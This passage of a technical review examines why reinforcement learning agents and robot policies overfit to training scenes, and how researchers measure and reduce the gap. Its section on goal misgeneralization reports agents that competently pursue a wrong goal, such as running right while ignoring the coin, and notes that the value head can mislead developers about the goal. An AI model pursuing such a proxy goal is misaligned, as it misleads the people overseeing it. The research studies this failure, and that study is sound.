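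With 100 CoinRun levels, both agents had nearly perfect scores in training and failed a third of the new levels. With 4,000, the deeper network scored almost as well on new levels as in training, while the simple one still scored 12 points lower. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network as well as the game. The agent with the unlimited supply saw about two million levels, or one every 128 steps, and had little chance to memorize any of them.

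The gap between performance on training scenes and on new ones also depends heavily on the task. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent had to find its way through a maze while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Cobbe and colleagues again used the deeper network and added a memory. After training on 16,000 mazes, the agent solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

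The same researchers used a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels to compare remedies. Standard techniques from supervised learning, including penalizing large weights and covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, all raised success on new levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than any of these. The quiet games in the Indoor-Training Effect differ because the agents there practised in one game instead of a small set of levels they could memorize.

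Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the measurement to 16 generated games, called Procgen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps per set. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took up to 10,000 training levels.

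They also imitated the older way of training, in which the agent always plays the same levels in the same order. It starts on the first level, moves on when it succeeds and starts again when it fails. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

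A large limitation of these game results for robots is that the same program made both the training and test levels. For example, every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so testing on more levels can't show whether an agent looks for the coin or simply runs to the right.

### Ten to 10,000 houses

Deitke and colleagues trained household agents to find an object of a given type, such as a television, on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generated houses. They then tested the agents in four collections of scenes that their own program had not made. ArchitecTHOR consists of ten houses that artists designed only for testing. RoboTHOR has rooms made of movable wall panels, AI2-iTHOR has hand-modelled single rooms, and HM3D consists of 3D scans of real buildings.

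| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, success rose by 11 to 13 points with each tenfold increase in training houses and showed no sign of levelling off. The ArchitecTHOR results are less regular, and in HM3D the agent trained on 10,000 houses did no better than the one trained on 100.

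Deitke and colleagues trained all four agents until each succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, so differences in training success cannot explain the differences in the table. But an agent needs longer to reach 80% on 10,000 houses than on ten, which it can partly memorize. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training, and we cannot tell how much from this experiment.

An agent can fail in a new collection of scenes because the scenes are unfamiliar, or because the task there would be too hard for it even if they were familiar. Deitke and colleagues' main model, trained only on generated houses, succeeded in 9% of attempts in the HM3D challenge. After further training on HM3D's own scenes, it reached 53%, close to the best competing entries. The network could therefore do the task but had lacked experience with scanned buildings. HM3D also runs in a different simulator,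 Habitat, so the drop reflects changes in both scenery and software.

### One to 100 tabletop scenes

Choi and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to a large pretrained robot model, using the same batch size for every policy. Each figure in the table is the average of three training runs, with 100 attempts per scene.

| Training scenes | Success on training scenes | Success on held-out scenes | Gap in points |
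|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in 9.6% of attempts on the held-out scenes. Training on a single scene raised this to 53.2%, a gain of 43.6 points, and training on 50 scenes instead of one added another 24.7 points. Most of the improvement on held-out scenes therefore came from practising the task at all. A policy can overfit badly to one scene and still perform much better on others than it did before reinforcement learning.

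Fifty scenes is also far fewer than the thousands that the game agents needed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the game agents started from random weights, while the arm's model had already learned from many demonstrations of picking and placing. The simulator also varied the camera, the lighting and the positions of the objects between attempts, and Choi and colleagues did not count these variations as new scenes.

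The gap between success on training scenes and success on held-out scenes can shrink because held-out success rises or because training success falls. When the number of training scenes increased from one to 50, the gap fell by 38.5 points. Held-out success rose by 24.7 points and training success fell by 13.8, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from doing worse on the training scenes. From 25 scenes to 50, the gap fell by 4.1 points, of which 3.8 came from lower training success. Held-out success rose by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

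An agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero between training and held-out success. Cobbe and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in Procgen, where a few games had a small gap only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels. Choi and colleagues also warn against using the gap on its own, and report it together with success on the held-out scenes. Held-out success is the more useful of the two numbers.

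Training scores can also rise as the number of training levels grows. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, the agent's training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the recovery to the range of difficulty in a large set, because the agent learns skills on easy levels that help it with hard ones. When this happens, training and test scores rise together, and the gap alone would not show most of the progress.

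Held-out success hardly changed between 25 and 50 scenes. At 50 scenes, the policies did nearly as well on new scenes as on their training scenes, and perfect transfer would have raised held-out success only to 80.5%. Going higher would also require better performance on the training scenes, so the plateau does not show that 25 scenes are enough for this task.

The reason training success stayed at about 80% is less clear. Choi and colleagues suspect that each scene gets too few attempts when a fixed budget is split among more scenes. The single-scene policies' 94.3% success supports this, since it shows that the arm can do much better with enough practice in one scene. But that figure comes from only three scenes, one per run, which may have been easier than average.

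A fixed budget does not always have this effect. In CoinRun, the deeper network solved about 98% of its training levels whether it had 1,000 of them or an unlimited supply, so what it learned in one level evidently carried over to others. A large enough total budget may have the same result for the arm. If longer training on the same 50 scenes raised success on both groups, the budget would be the cause of the plateau. If it raised success on neither, the cause would be the model, the single camera or the scenes.

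### Test sets at increasing distance

Researchers can look for the different kinds of overfitting with a series of test sets, each sharing less with the training setup:

1. new scenes from the same generator,
2. scenes with objects from another source,
3. scenes from another generator altogether,
4. scenes in another simulator,
5. the real world.

Few studies run the whole series of tests. Choi and colleagues used only one simulator, but they tested on three outside collections of scenes. The first consists of three hand-designed scenes from SimplerEnv. The researchers composed the scenes in the other two, using Google's published 3D scans of real products for one and objects from Hunyuan3D-2.1, a different generative model, for the other. For each collection, the table gives a result from training on close to the largest number of scenes.

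| Test scenes | Object kinds absent from the 100 generated scenes | Untuned model | Tuned policy | Gap to its training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator | not counted | 9.6% | 77.9% (50 training scenes) | 2.6 |
| SimplerEnv | not counted | 23.7% | 74.3% (100) | 4.6 |
| Hunyuan3D | 48 of 100 objects | 10.2% | 63.3% (50) | 17.2 |
| Google scans | 18 of 25 objects | 12.1% | 62.7% (25) | 21.6 |

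For the 50-scene policies, the gap was 2.6 points on scenes from their own generator and 17.2 points on the Hunyuan3D scenes, so testing on scenes from the training generator overstated how well they would do elsewhere.

The cause is harder to establish, because the Hunyuan3D scenes had new kinds of objects and new tasks as well as a new look. One of those tasks, putting a toothbrush on a soap dish, resembles nothing in the training scenes.

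The untuned model succeeded in 10.2% of attempts on the Hunyuan3D scenes and 9.6% on the held-out generated ones, so the Hunyuan3D scenes were apparently not harder in themselves, although a real difference in difficulty could easily go unnoticed at such low rates. The gap is therefore more likely to reflect what the policies had practised on, which could be the look of EmbodiedGen's objects or simply the range of objects.

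The SimplerEnv result suggests that the range of objects is the cause, because the 100-scene policy lost only 4.6 points there even though those scenes also came from another source. But the untuned model was already twice as good on SimplerEnv as on the other collections, probably because SimplerEnv scenes imitate the setting of the robot demonstrations used to train it. In these experiments, "held out" means held out of reinforcement learning, so the pretraining data may have included something very similar.

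To settle this, researchers would need four groups of test scenes: familiar and unfamiliar kinds of objects from each of the two generators. A low score on familiar fruit and cups from Hunyuan3D would be a sign of overfitting to the training generator's style. If the arm failed on unfamiliar kinds from either generator, it would mainly need to train on more kinds of objects.

Adding training scenes also improved success on the outside collections. Increasing the number of training scenes from one to 50 raised success by 20.6 points on the Hunyuan3D scenes and by 24.7 points on new scenes from EmbodiedGen, the original generator. Most of the gain from variety was therefore not specific to EmbodiedGen.

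Variety also depends on more than the number of scenes. The policy trained on SimplerEnv's three hand-designed scenes reached 35.2% on the Google scans and 38.4% on the Hunyuan3D objects, two collections that favour neither training set. Policies trained on three generated scenes reached about 49% and 50%. Policies trained on a single generated scene reached 42.3% and 42.7%, still somewhat better than the policy trained on the hand-designed scenes.

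An agent can score higher on an unfamiliar collection of scenes because those scenes are easier. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) trained an agent on 800 HM3D scans to explore buildings from camera images alone. It tested the agent on 100 other HM3D scans, on 86 scans from an older collection called Gibson, and in worlds made by a generative model. After 1,024 steps the agent had seen 74.9% of the average HM3D building and 82.4% of the average Gibson building. Competing methods also covered more of the Gibson buildings, so those were probably easier to explore, and the higher score does not show that the agent generalizes better to unfamiliar collections. A comparison between collections therefore needs a reference, such as an untuned model or an agent trained on the new collection itself.

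### The test on a real arm

Choi and colleagues tested two models on a real arm in 12 scenes. The untuned model succeeded in 26 of 120 attempts (21.7%), and the policy trained on all 100 generated scenes succeeded in 90 of 120 (75%).

A standard way to put an interval around such a rate is the Wilson formula. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed success rate, $n$ for the number of attempts and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

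$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 90 successes in 120 attempts, this gives 67% to 82%. For the untuned model's 26 successes it gives 15% to 30%.

The formula treats all 120 attempts as independent, although they come from only 12 scenes. The tuned policy's results ranged from five successes out of ten, when it had to put a screwdriver in a basket, to ten out of ten with an eraser and a notebook. If each scene counts as one observation, the standard deviation is 17.3 percentage points and the standard error is 5.0. With the multiplier of 2.20 for 12 observations, the interval widens to 64–86%. Results for single scenes are very uncertain, since five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

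None of this threatens the main comparison. The tuned policy did better in all 12 scenes, by at least 30 points in each.

However, the test does not show that the variety of training scenes helped on the real arm. Only one of the two policies had five days of reinforcement learning in 100 scenes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the variety. In simulation, training on one scene was enough for most of the gain on unseen tables, and the same could be true in reality. To find out, Choi and colleagues would have needed to test a third policy on the arm, trained for as long on a single scene. At ten attempts per scene, that means 120 more attempts, which is little work compared with the five days of training.

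The real tables were also partly familiar to the agent. One task, putting a banana on a bowl, is among the tasks in the 100 generated scenes. Other real scenes contained new things, such as the screwdriver, which the untuned model never placed. The physics and the camera images were new in every real scene, and no simulated test set can check how the agent handles them. Many of the remaining failures happened because an object rolled or slid out of the arm's reach and the arm could not try again.

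### Other evidence on variety

Most studies of simulated driving find that training on more scenarios improves generalization. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained driving policies on 100 to 100,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, using *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars. With 10,000 training scenarios, performance did not differ significantly between training and new scenarios. The policy reached its destination in 99.81% of 10,000 new scenarios and collided in 0.44%. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the gap between training and new scenes mostly disappears at 20,000 training scenes.

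In self-play, however, the test traffic behaves like the training traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also tested policies among cars that replayed human drivers' recorded paths. Training on more varied roads helped even with this unfamiliar traffic. Collisions with these cars fell from 25.2% to 2% as the number of training scenarios rose from 10 to 50,000. When the researchers also kept the policy close to a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 14% to 0.7%.

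More training without more variety seems to help much less. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals, among copies of themselves and among simple rule-based cars that keep their distance. The collision rate was about ten times as high among the rule-based cars as among copies, and it did not steadily improve with training. The policies had apparently adapted to how their own copies drive, which test scenarios with new roads but the same kind of traffic would not have revealed.

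Results for robot arms conflict. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), a study of fisheye cameras on robot arms, found that more training scenes clearly improved average success in unseen ones. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers trained a policy on 50,000 simulated demonstrations and were surprised to find that varying the number of environments these came from had little effect. They offer two explanations: the shapes of objects and the ways of handling them may matter more than the scenery, and each environment contained several rooms, so even a few environments offered many different backgrounds.

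In the same study, increasing the number of kinds of object from 10 to 100 improved success in simulation but not in the real-world tests. Someone who looked only at the simulated scores would have wrongly expected the real robot to improve too.

The disagreement becomes smaller once "variety" is split into variety of scenes and variety of objects. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group of policies trained on up to 16 scenes that all had the same object to handle, and another trained on up to eight different objects, with one scene for each. The researchers then tested both groups in new scenes with the familiar object, and with eight new objects.

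Training on more scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 points, depending on the training method. With new objects, the same policies did worse than the model they had started from. One of the two methods recovered as the number of scenes grew, and the other did not. With eight training tasks each, policies trained on varied scenes did 6.6 points better in new scenes than policies trained on varied objects, which did 9.4 points better with new objects.

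Each of Choi and colleagues' scenes had both a new background and new objects, so either could have caused the rise from 53.2% to 77.9%. If the objects caused most of it, developers could save a lot of computing by reusing backgrounds, which take 25 of the 47 minutes needed to build a scene.

In *EgoVerse* (2026), models trained on videos of people doing household tasks generalized better when the videos covered more scenes, up to 16. With the total length of video fixed at four hours, more scenes still helped, and adding more people helped less as the number of scenes grew. These results give some support for training on more scenes, but they are weaker evidence than a success rate because the researchers used an offline score, without a robot carrying out the task.

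### Predicting generalization from the network's weights

Testing every agent in hundreds of new scenes takes time. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict an agent's success in new environments from its network weights alone. They trained thousands of small agents, measured each one's average reward in new environments, and trained a second network to predict that reward.

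The experiments used two games. In Minigrid, a simple maze game, each agent trained in one maze and was tested in 1,000 others. In CoinRun, each agent trained on 20 levels and was tested on 500 new ones. One version of the predictor received the raw weights, and the other received only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest value. In Minigrid, the correlation between predicted and actual reward was 0.94 for raw weights and 0.89 for statistics. In CoinRun, it was 0.42 for raw weights and 0.57 for statistics. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between agents, which is too little for the predictor to replace a test.

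The method also requires held-out scenes, because the researchers trained the predictor on agents whose scores in new environments they had already measured. There is no reason to trust its predictions for another task or another kind of network. For a robot model with three billion weights, it is infeasible to train the thousands of models that the predictor would need as examples.

It is also unclear what the predictor detects. It was trained to predict reward in new environments, not the gap. The CoinRun agents had trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the original CoinRun study, so many of them had probably learned very little. The predictor may partly be separating agents that learned something from agents that learned nothing, which success on the training levels would also show.

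Moulin and colleagues then added the predicted score to the training objective, so that the algorithm favoured weights with high predicted scores. An agent trained this way could end up with weights that raise the predicted score without improving its performance. To check for this, they tested 30 agents per method in 1,000 environments not used to train the predictor. On average, the agents trained with the added term did better than ordinary ones in both games, and did so earlier in training.

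## What an overfitted agent has learned instead of the task

A gap in success rate between training and held-out scenes shows that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, because held-out scenes usually differ from training scenes in many ways. To find the cause, researchers take scenes in which the agent succeeds, change one feature and measure how much its success rate falls.

### Changing one feature at a time

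*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) did this with LIBERO, the benchmark whose test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. It tested ten models, several of them variants of one another, changing one of seven features at a time. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT was trained only on demonstrations, while RIPT-VLA was also trained with reinforcement learning. Both succeed in about 97% of attempts on the unchanged tasks.

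| Changed feature | Average drop, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | 62 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Layout of the objects | 30 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Background textures | 23 | 4.7 | 7.1 |

A model that mostly ignores its instructions can appear to understand language well, because rewording them has little effect on its success. Rewording lowered the models' success relatively little, and in OpenVLA-OFT's case this was because it mostly ignored the instructions. When the researchers gave it no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, and it fell significantly only on long tasks with several steps.

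The models tolerated new lighting because they could rely on a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little with the light in the room. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts using only the wrist camera. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

The layout tests added unfamiliar objects to the table and moved the target object. Adding objects did little harm to five of the models, but moving the target did a lot. Zhou and colleagues used a similar benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, to measure how far an object could be moved before the models failed. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 when the object was moved more than 0.2 units, while the newer π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

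LIBERO-PRO's results on reworded instructions may not be valid. According to a bug report on the project's code page, cited in *RageVLA* (2026), the new wording never reaches the policy. If the report is correct, a high score in that category doesn't show whether the policy understands language.

Tests of single features also underestimate the damage when several features change together. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per combination. If two changes each halved success and acted independently, a quarter of the original success would remain. The measured success was consistently lower than expected from independent effects. A robot in a new kitchen faces a new camera angle, new lighting and new positions at once, so its success there could be much lower than in any row of the table.

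Newer models' scores drop less when the tasks are altered. *RoboSeed* reports on a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for another. But a good average can hide a specific weakness. The best model in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained only on standard LIBERO and scored 77.3% overall. It scored 88.4% under camera changes but only 36.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The ΔWAM model scored 96.2% with different starting poses, so the weakness is not inherent in the task.

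### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a changed scene because it no longer does anything sensible, or because it competently does the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the second failure in CoinRun. They trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin at random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

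The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by touching the coin. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent has learned something other than the task. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. Most of the agent's successes were therefore probably accidental, and its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

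Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that separates the two failures. It asks which explains the agent's path $\tau$ better: a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal, or a mixture of arbitrary policies. The first mixture is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $\eta(R)$ is its prior probability, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take the path $\tau$. The second mixture, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of sum over policies without a goal. An agent has the wrong goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and 6.7% for one that had memorized a path and got lost. The sums are intractable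 for large environments, so researchers have to guess which wrong goal the agent has learned and design a scene that tests the guess.

"Go right" was a guess about the agent's goal, and "go to the wall at the end" would have explained the same behaviour. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. However, the value head's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. A developer who inspected only the value head would have misidentified the policy's goal.

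An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was an error given what the agent had learned from. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

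Robot models can fail in the same way. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both objects in view. Success on such tasks dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task instead. They still moved competently, but towards the wrong object, whereas an arm that closes on air because the object has moved has lost its competence. This difference matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that gets stuck.

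### Why ordinary training rewards commitment

The coin experiment changes the kind of scene between training and testing. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning agents have trouble generalizing even when new scenes come from the same generator. After training on a limited number of scenes, an agent cannot be sure how a new one works. The best policy for new scenes accounts for this uncertainty, but little uncertainty remains in the training scenes, so accounting for it earns no extra reward there.

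Suppose a robot has to find a charger behind one of two doors, and a drawing on the wall indicates the right one. The robot has memorized its training drawings, but reads only 80% of new ones correctly. If it opens the wrong door, it loses one point and faces the same two doors again, for up to ten attempts. It can look through a window first to see where the charger is, but loses 0.1 points for doing so. The table gives the expected number of points lost under four policies.

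| Policy | Training drawings | New drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the door that seems right | 0 | 2.0 |
| Open that door two-thirds of the time, the other one-third | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Open that door, then switch if it was wrong | 0 | 0.2 |
| Look through the window first | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first policy never opens a wrong door in training. With a new drawing it chooses wrongly 20% of the time and then opens the same wrong door ten times, for an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 wrong openings. Switching doors after a mistake reduces the average to 0.2, but the robot must remember its first attempt. It has no reason to learn this in training, where the first attempt is always correct. Looking through the window works best with new drawings, but training eliminates it because going straight to the right door is better in every training scene. Committing to a door beats looking only if the robot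 reads more than 99% of new drawings correctly.

The second policy is for a robot without memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that such a robot should choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two answers have chances of 80% and 20%, it should choose the first twice as often as the second. The robot should be decisive in familiar scenes and hedge only where it is unsure, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a general solution.

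They call the underlying decision problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Here the missing information is how the new scene works, and it is missing only because the agent has had too little training. If $D$ is what the agent has seen in training and $M$ is a possible version of the world consistent with it, the expected return in testing is

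$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

Ordinary training instead maximizes the return as if the training scenes were the whole world.

An experiment with an image task confirmed the effect. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could guess again after a mistake. When trained with a standard algorithm, it kept repeating its wrong guesses on new pictures. One variant guessed at random, and another ruled out labels after a mistake. Both did better than the standard algorithm on new pictures, although all three scored the same in training.

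For realistic games, the researchers approximated the uncertainty by training four policies, each on a different random sample of the levels. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability, and each of the four was penalized during training for disagreeing with it. With 200 training levels, the combined policy scored higher on new levels than ordinary PPO in three Procgen games and about the same in a fourth. With only 50 mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, but the combined policy avoided this decline.

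This method probably wouldn't help with the misplaced coin. In every sample of CoinRun levels, the coin is at the end of each level, so all four policies could learn to run right, and their actions wouldn't differ.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

A good reason to expect reinforcement learning to generalize better than imitation is that an agent learning by trial and error practices recovering from its own mistakes. A model that copies demonstrations is trained mostly on situations that a competent demonstrator gets into, so a small error puts it in a less familiar situation, where it is likely to make another.

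*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on a pick-and-place task, using the model OpenVLA. Training used 16 tables and 16 objects, and varied the positions of the object and the container. The test scenes included nine new objects, 16 new containers and five new tables, and some objects moved during an attempt. Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation when positions changed or objects moved, and moderately better with new objects and instructions. With new textures and backgrounds, the two methods did about equally well.

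The LIBERO-Plus results are less favourable to reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA, the model trained with it, lost about as much as OpenVLA-OFT under every change, and scored 68.4% on the full benchmark, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. A new starting pose lowered RIPT-VLA's score by 60.8 points, although Liu and colleagues' results would suggest an advantage there. Trial and error can only teach an agent to recover in situations that it can reach in its training scenes. Liu and colleagues' agent practised with objects and containers in varied positions, while standard LIBERO tasks hardly vary, which may explain the different results.

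In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) started with two models that had learned from demonstrations and trained them further with PPO on ten LIBERO tasks. They then tested the models on the five visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, which include camera angle and object layout.

| Model and training | Original tasks | Changed scenes | Gap in points |
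|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 78.8% | 56.7% | 22.1 |
| π0.5, then PPO | 93.2% | 73.9% | 19.3 |
| π0.5, then PPO with altered images | 98.0% | 81.7% | 16.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, imitation only | 42.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, then PPO | 95.4% | 66.0% | 29.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, then PPO with altered images | 96.4% | 76.0% | 20.4 |

PPO raised success in changed scenes by 17 points for π0.5 and 39 for GR00T. Most of this gain accompanied better performance on the original tasks, and GR00T's gap between the original tasks and the changed scenes nearly doubled. Success in changed scenes as a share of success on the original tasks rose somewhat, from 72% to 79% for π0.5 and from 64% to 69% for GR00T. The comparison is also biased towards reinforcement learning, because the imitation-only models were still well short of what they could achieve and did not get the same amount of further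 training on demonstrations.

The gaps are only approximate. Before PPO, π0.5 succeeded in 89.2% of tasks with changed textures and 78.8% of the original tasks. New textures are unlikely to make a task easier, so the two sets of tasks probably differ in difficulty for other reasons.

In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a planning model that sends instructions to a fixed robot policy scored 19.2% on LIBERO-Plus without training, 66.7% after imitation learning, and 72.2% after reinforcement learning was added. Some of the final 5.5-point gain may be due to the extra training rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

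Reinforcement learning shows its clearest advantage over imitation in models that answer in text instead of moving a robot. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested a vision-language model on a navigation task with unfamiliar images. Reinforcement learning raised success from 16.7% to 77.8%, while imitation lowered it to 11.1%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) suggests that the advantage comes mainly from the difficulty of the training examples rather than from trial and error, because reinforcement learning gets most of its signal from examples of medium difficulty. When the researchers trained a model by imitation on only those examples, its accuracy on unfamiliar data was 0.93 points higher than with reinforcement learning. If this also holds for robots, selecting better demonstrations could provide some of the same benefit with much less computing, but nobody has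 shown this for the robot models discussed here.

### How much the remedies help

Altering the camera images during training mainly addresses dependence on the appearance of particular scenes, and to some extent on the generator's visual style. Grooten and Vanschoren blended each image with a random photograph or shifted it by a few pixels. The best version raised success in changed scenes by 7.8 points for π0.5 and 10.0 for GR00T. The gains were largest where the alteration resembled the change being tested. Blending raised π0.5's success under image noise from 40.7% to 67.8%, and shifting raised GR00T's success under camera changes from 39.4% to 58.8%.

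These gains depended on giving only the value head the altered images. When the policy, the part that chooses actions, also received them, training collapsed and success fell to about 0.1%. The policy could therefore benefit only indirectly, through better estimates of which actions were good. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran each configuration once and chose the best alteration for each model by its score on the test benchmark. Blending, the better choice for π0.5, did not improve GR00T's average.

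Regularization, which restricts what the network can learn, has had smaller effects on robot models. One method trains the policy to accept a range of similar actions instead of a single correct one. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) reports that it gains 5.1 points with visual changes, 6.1 with new objects and instructions, and 4.4 with changed positions. The method makes the policy less dependent on exact training situations, but it cannot supply information missing from all the training scenes.

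Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two agents that each try to make the other react to irrelevant differences in the image. They report significant gains on Procgen and derive a lower bound on the return in new scenes:

$$\zeta(\pi) \geq \eta(\pi) - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the expected return over all scenes, $\eta$ is the return in the training scenes, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $M$ is the probability that a random scene belongs to the training set. For a generator with billions of possible scenes, $M$ is practically zero. The bound then subtracts twice the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for this method therefore comes from the experiments.

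Training on more scenes makes an agent less dependent on particular ones, but it stops the agent relying on a pattern in the generator's scenes only if some of them break that pattern. In CoinRun, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end did not learn to look for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too. The maze game needed more variety, as an agent trained with its goal in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the goal could appear in quite a large area during training.

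Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software produced the variations for training and testing, so the model may have partly learned how that software varies a scene.

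Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the wrong goal without adding any rewards from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained on the new kind of level with the chosen hypothesis as its reward. It got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. The method is proprietary to a company that employs some of the researchers, and it requires access to the new kind of level before the test.

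None of these remedies corrects errors in the simulator's physics, and none was designed for an adversary with predictable habits. Targeted variety also requires someone to notice the habit first. A developer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always at the end won't think to move it. This is one reason to let a program search for scenes where the agent falls far short of the best possible return.

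## Generating new scenes from the agent's failures

A program that searches for useful training scenes works in a loop:

1. It runs the current agent in a batch of scenes and records the results.
2. It scores each scene by how much the agent stands to gain from practising there.
3. It keeps the scenes with the highest scores, or makes new ones that resemble them.
4. The agent trains on these scenes.
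5. The program starts again with the improved agent, because the old scores no longer apply.

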